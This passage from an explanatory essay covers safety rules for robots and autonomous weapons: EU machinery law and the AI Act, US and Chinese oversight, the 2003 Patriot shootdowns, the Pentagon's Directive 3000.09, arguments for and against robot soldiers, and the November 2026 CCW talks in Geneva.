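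They are right about standards, but moving machinery to another law has not made workers wait longer, because the AI Act's own duties for products now also start in August 2028. The postponement of those duties did make workers wait an extra year. The Machinery Regulation will require some records before then, at least for self-evolving systems. But makers must keep them only so that national authorities can check compliance, which doesn't help a safety representative who wants to know why the forklift failed to brake.

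Nobody knows what the new rules will contain, which is a better reason for concern. The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely to make a machine more efficient or convenient. The planner that decides what a humanoid robot does next could easily fall outside this definition, even though its mistakes could hurt somebody.

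Other critics think the law still requires too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

Human oversight would come too late to stop the forklift just before a collision, but an oversight requirement could help earlier by making the system show the driver when it isn't working properly.

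### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government doesn't approve them before sale. Federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and don't test how well software drives. The vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, depends heavily on finding problems after vehicles are sold. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a June 2025 revision gives them five days to report the most serious ones.

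NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, though companies usually start one themselves. For a driverless car, a recall may be just a software update sent overnight. The EU's Machinery Regulation instead defines a recall as getting the product back from its user, but European authorities can also order a maker to correct a fault.

Unlike Europe's rules for machinery, the American system has produced public evidence. Researchers could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers partly because the company had to report them. But the system relies on honest reports, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving out details of its San Francisco crash. State permits can be a stronger control. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars about three weeks after that crash.

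The US has no comparable federal system for other robots. Its workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general duties, such as an employer's duty to remove recognised serious hazards. Employers must report workers' deaths and hospital admissions. If a humanoid robot kicked a spectator at a show, neither this rule nor the crash-reporting order would require a report.

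China's rules matter abroad because China has, by Koetsier's estimate, 95% of the humanoid market. The government has mostly promoted the industry. In 2023 the industry ministry published guidance on developing humanoids, in which safety is one aim among many. In July 2024 industry groups in Shanghai issued governance guidelines that call for humanoids to protect human dignity and safety, and for makers to set up risk warnings and emergency responses. Early in 2026 a committee under the ministry published a framework for national humanoid standards, one part of which covers safety and ethics.

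None of these documents is a binding law on how a humanoid must behave near people, although China's general product quality and workplace safety laws still apply. A Chinese company selling machinery in the EU has to meet European requirements, and its importer shares responsibility for checking that it does. European rules may therefore influence robot design in China before Chinese law requires the same precautions.

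### Slow laws, changing machines and small firms

A European standard takes six years on average to develop, and a robot company can release several models in that time. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes that would cut the average to four years (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), but that would still be slow for humanoids.

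EUROGIP notes that legal safety requirements for machines apply in full even without AI standards. For example, the requirement that errors in control logic must not create hazards covers robots that nobody had imagined when lawmakers wrote it. The Commission can also require independent assessment for a type of machine by adding it to a list, if the machine is seriously dangerous and has no suitable standards. Humanoids seem to be good candidates. But without a standard, each assessor has to decide how far people should stay from a robot that might fall over, and assessors may disagree.

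Certification examines a machine once, but the machine may change afterwards. The Machinery Regulation treats some later alterations as a "substantial modification", which can make whoever carries them out responsible for a new assessment. The definition covers only changes the maker did not foresee or plan, so a software update planned from the beginning does not count, however much it alters the robot's behaviour.

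A general-purpose robot can also change its job without any update. ISO holds that only a robot's application can be certified as safe for working alongside people, and the standard does not use the term "collaborative robot". The same arm is much more dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt than a box of paper tissues. Certifying the application works in a factory where the arm does one job for years, but it is hard to do for a humanoid that carries laundry and, an hour later, a pan of boiling water.

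CEMA notes that a maker's risk assessment for a self-evolving machine has to consider how the machine will behave later. This is part of the solution, but it depends on predicting behaviour that even the maker may not expect.

Certification is more reliable when it covers limits that the learning software cannot alter. If the separation monitor is independent and its settings are locked, its approval remains useful after the robot learns a new way to move, provided the robot doesn't become faster or harder to stop. Regulators need reports on robots in use to identify harms that no fixed limit can prevent. The rules the Commission has to add by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, so Europe should eventually have something closer to the American reporting system. Reports don't guarantee a quick repair, though, as Waymo's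 trouble with school buses shows.

Compliance also favours large firms, because much of the cost is the same however many robots a company sells. A €200,000 assessment would add €20 to the price of each robot for a company that sold 10,000, and €4,000 for one that sold 50. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to the committees that write the standards. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business association SMEUnited warns that the Commission's October proposal could limit small firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation.

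The Commission says its proposal would increase small firms' participation and give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law. The Omnibus extends some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies, including lower maximum fines, to slightly larger ones. For a small company, using a standard's published formula is also much cheaper than working out a safe distance from scratch.

Governments could go further and pay part of a small company's assessment costs. Lowering the safety requirement for these companies would be much harder to defend, because the woman walking towards the arm needs the same 0.99 metres of separation from it whether a start-up or a multinational built it.

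## Weapons that select their own targets

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and its approach would not suit them, because a monitor that stops a machine whenever a person comes near would make most weapons useless. A death caused by a weapon, unlike an injury caused by a factory robot, may not mean that anything went wrong, so investigators first have to find out whom the weapon's users meant to hit.

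US military policy uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers civilian harm beyond what the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An officer who deliberately sends a weapon to bomb a market full of civilians commits a war crime, but the weapon has not malfunctioned.

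### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on types from all over the world, and a descending aircraft fitted them. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought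 that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the commander had ordered the crew only to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The operator at Tempe was looking at her phone, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was watching the screen and following its training. The crew made the mistake because the information on the screen was wrong. Keeping a human in the loop adds little protection if everything that person knows comes from the machine.

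In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The system had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and hit at least eight, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low error rate could make a large share of alarms false. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control.

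### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. Its stated aim was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause unintended engagements. Among the causes, FAS quotes malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors, cyberattacks and failures in "human-machine interaction". The department revised the directive in January 2023. The 2023 version has four main requirements:

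- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
- It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator.
- Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use.

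The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles don't need the senior reviews, so a new Patriot would probably be exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the provision for waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

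These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

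### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks autonomous weapons could save civilians. His argument, which he set out in papers and a book from 2007 onwards, runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers commit many war crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A robot has no such feelings. It also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure.
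3. Engineers can eventually make robots recognise lawful targets and judge proportionality at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Armies that use such robots will therefore kill fewer people unlawfully.

The evidence about the soldiers is good. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, and troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its crew, under stress, believed the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computer showed it climbing.

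In that case people misread the machine's correct output, whereas in the Patriot cases they trusted output that was wrong. These incidents don't show which kind of error is more common.

A robot's lack of fear and anger is also less of an advantage than it seems. A landmine feels neither, and it kills whoever steps on it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoking them, since pity can make a soldier refuse to shoot a child. Soldiers can refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, but a robot will obey unless somebody has built in a rule against it and nobody has switched that rule off.

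A robot has an advantage over a soldier because it can wait for a suspicious man to come close enough for a better look without risking a soldier's life. But the army has to be willing to lose the robot, and a commander with few robots may not be.

### Recognising civilians and judging proportionality

Most of Arkin's argument depends on the claim that robots will recognise lawful targets. The laws of war protect anyone who is neither a member of an armed force nor taking a direct part in the fighting. They require an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. A tank has a characteristic shape and heat signature, but a civilian doesn't. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected within a second.

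The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, submitted proposals to the UN talks on these weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a military could use autonomous weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Those at risk include wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

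Arkin can answer that soldiers also make these mistakes, and that a robot only has to make fewer. This is a fair standard, and a machine could plausibly meet it for some targets. The ICRC sees much less risk in attacks on things that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and radars, than in attacks on a civilian bus that carries troops for a while before returning to passenger service. A weapon trained to recognise the bus as a target would still do so after the troops had got off.

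Proportionality is harder to judge. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Military planners already use software to estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but it doesn't calculate how many deaths a target would justify. The value of destroying a bridge, for instance, depends on whether an enemy column plans to cross it tomorrow or has already gone another way.

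Autonomy also forces people to make this judgement earlier. A gunner who shells a bridge at noon has one attack to assess. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and must therefore assess every strike it could make while it is active. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for tanks for six hours. It might find a tank in an empty field at nine o'clock, or the same tank beside a school at noon. Before launching the drone, the commander has to be satisfied that both attacks would be lawful, or set limits that rule out any that would not be.

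The record of existing weapons doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons would make civilians safer. The US government argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can "reduce the risks to civilians" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC answers in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that promoters of new weapons often make such claims, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation".

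Both sides are generalising from poor evidence. Most autonomous weapons now in use attack missiles, radars and ships in places without civilians, many are fixed in position, and an operator watches nearly all of them. Their record is weak evidence of how a robot would perform when hunting for fighters in a town. The devastation of recent wars is also poor evidence, because it depends heavily on how many bombs an army drops and what it is willing to hit, and much of the AI involved only advises people. Outsiders can check the mileage and crash count of Waymo's cars, but no army publishes comparable figures for its weapons. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until robots meet his standard, so for now his practical advice is close to the ICRC's.

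### The argument from dignity

Some critics would still object to Arkin's robots even if they became more accurate than soldiers. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, argues in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) that no machine should ever choose who lives and who dies. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office told reporters that some decisions, above all the decision to take a life, must always stay with human beings. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert says that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

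The reasoning behind these statements is that killing a person is permissible only if somebody has understood what it means to take that life and judged that there is enough reason to do so. A machine can't do either, so it wrongs the person it kills, even if the laws of war would have allowed a soldier to kill the same person.

The obvious reply is that a man killed by a robot is no worse off than a man killed by a shell. The gunner who fired the shell was probably miles away, aiming at a grid reference, and never considered the man. It is unclear why someone must consider each victim of a robot if this is not required for artillery.

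Defenders of the argument can say that a person may be wronged without being worse off. If a judge convicts a thief by tossing a coin, the thief has a real complaint, even if he is guilty and would have received the same sentence anyway. But this comparison is weaker in war than it first appears, because an enemy soldier, unlike a thief, is not entitled to a trial. Armies may attack soldiers because of the side they are on, without examining them individually.

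Shelling still differs from using an autonomous weapon, because a commander who orders shelling has decided that these people, at this place and time, are a target. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a description, and the weapon kills whoever later fits it. Landmines share this feature, and someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can consistently object to mines too. Sparrow's argument that someone must answer for deaths in war draws on a similar idea of respect.

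The dignity objection is harder to sustain if robots save lives. If soldiers attacking a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and robots would kill six, sending the soldiers means four more deaths so that humans make the decisions. Few residents would choose that. Amanda Sharkey, a critic of armed robots, also concluded in 2019 that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. The argument is strongest outside war. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so they cannot treat someone as a target just for fitting a description.

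### Weapons nobody can predict

The ICRC and Türk also want to ban weapons whose behaviour people can't predict. They argue from existing law, which already forbids weapons, such as plague, that an attacker can't aim at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The user has to know roughly what a weapon will do to aim it or limit its effects. If nobody can know this about a particular autonomous weapon, using it is unlawful.

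Unpredictability alone doesn't justify banning weapons that select their own targets, because soldiers are unpredictable too. Unlike soldiers, though, these weapons can't stand trial, and a software fault may be present in every copy, so many of them could make the same mistake at once.

How strict the ban would be depends on its wording. Global Issues reports that Türk wants to ban weapons that their users can't "fully" understand, predict, explain and control, while Edwards uses the word "adequately" instead. No one fully understands a large neural network, so Türk's wording would rule out nearly any weapon that had learned to recognise its targets. Edwards's wording would allow one whose errors were rare and well measured. Similarly, a gunner can't predict where each shell will land, but tests show how widely shells scatter, which is enough to keep them away from a village.

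Applying the milder test to a weapon that learns in the laboratory and then stops is fairly straightforward. Testers run it many times in varied and realistic conditions and count its errors. If it makes none in 1,000 independent trials, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of three errors per thousand. The commander then has to consider how many chances to make a mistake the weapon will get. Suppose it takes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank:

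| Where it searches | Civilian vehicles it sees | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A strip of desert | 10 | 1% |
| A minor road | 200 | 18% |
| A motorway | 2,000 | 86% |

The software is the same in every row, but a weapon could be predictable enough in the desert and not on the motorway. This is why the ICRC wants limits on the area, duration and scale of each use as well as on the weapon itself.

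These figures apply only if conditions in the field match those in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to make sure they don't. The pedestrian in Tempe was not trying to confuse the car, but soldiers will disguise tanks as lorries. If the weapon's makers respond by loosening its criteria for identifying tanks, it will hit more real lorries.

A weapon that keeps learning after launch is much harder to approve, because its software has changed since it was tested. The ICRC singles out such weapons as potentially indiscriminate by nature. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 treats learning as a change that requires new testing, and nobody can retest a drone during a flight. Read strictly, the directive would prevent a weapon from changing its criteria for identifying targets while in the air.

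A drone could still learn some things, such as how to save fuel, as long as its learning software couldn't alter the types of target, the search area or the time limit. Even then, some care is needed, because a more economical route might take the drone over a motorway.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had begun to use them widely, and the ICRC cites this ban as a model. That is a little optimistic, since armies lost much less by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up autonomous weapons.

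By the summer of 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft that would forbid using an autonomous weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, a limit that an earlier version had included. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says the group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September. Løvold supports a treaty and harshly criticises both countries.

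The members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The United States opposed a treaty and proposed in its paper five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument, which it said states could adopt faster and update as technology changed. It argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. JURIST reports that Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants humanitarian concerns balanced against states' defence interests.

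The American point about updating is reasonable, because the technology is changing quickly. But a state can also abandon a non-binding rule quickly, and is most likely to do so in a war it is losing. Existing law does apply, as both countries and the ICRC agree, but it sets no specific limit on how large an area a weapon may search or for how long, and commanders would need those limits to use the weapon lawfully.

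Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported negotiations or were open to them. Its worldwide count of 130 supporters must include some from outside the CCW, which has only 128 members.

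The text got weaker through the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the members had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

There is no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and the members will decide afterwards whether it is binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

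Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2023 it affirmed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines also left the CCW and signed their own treaty in 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack.
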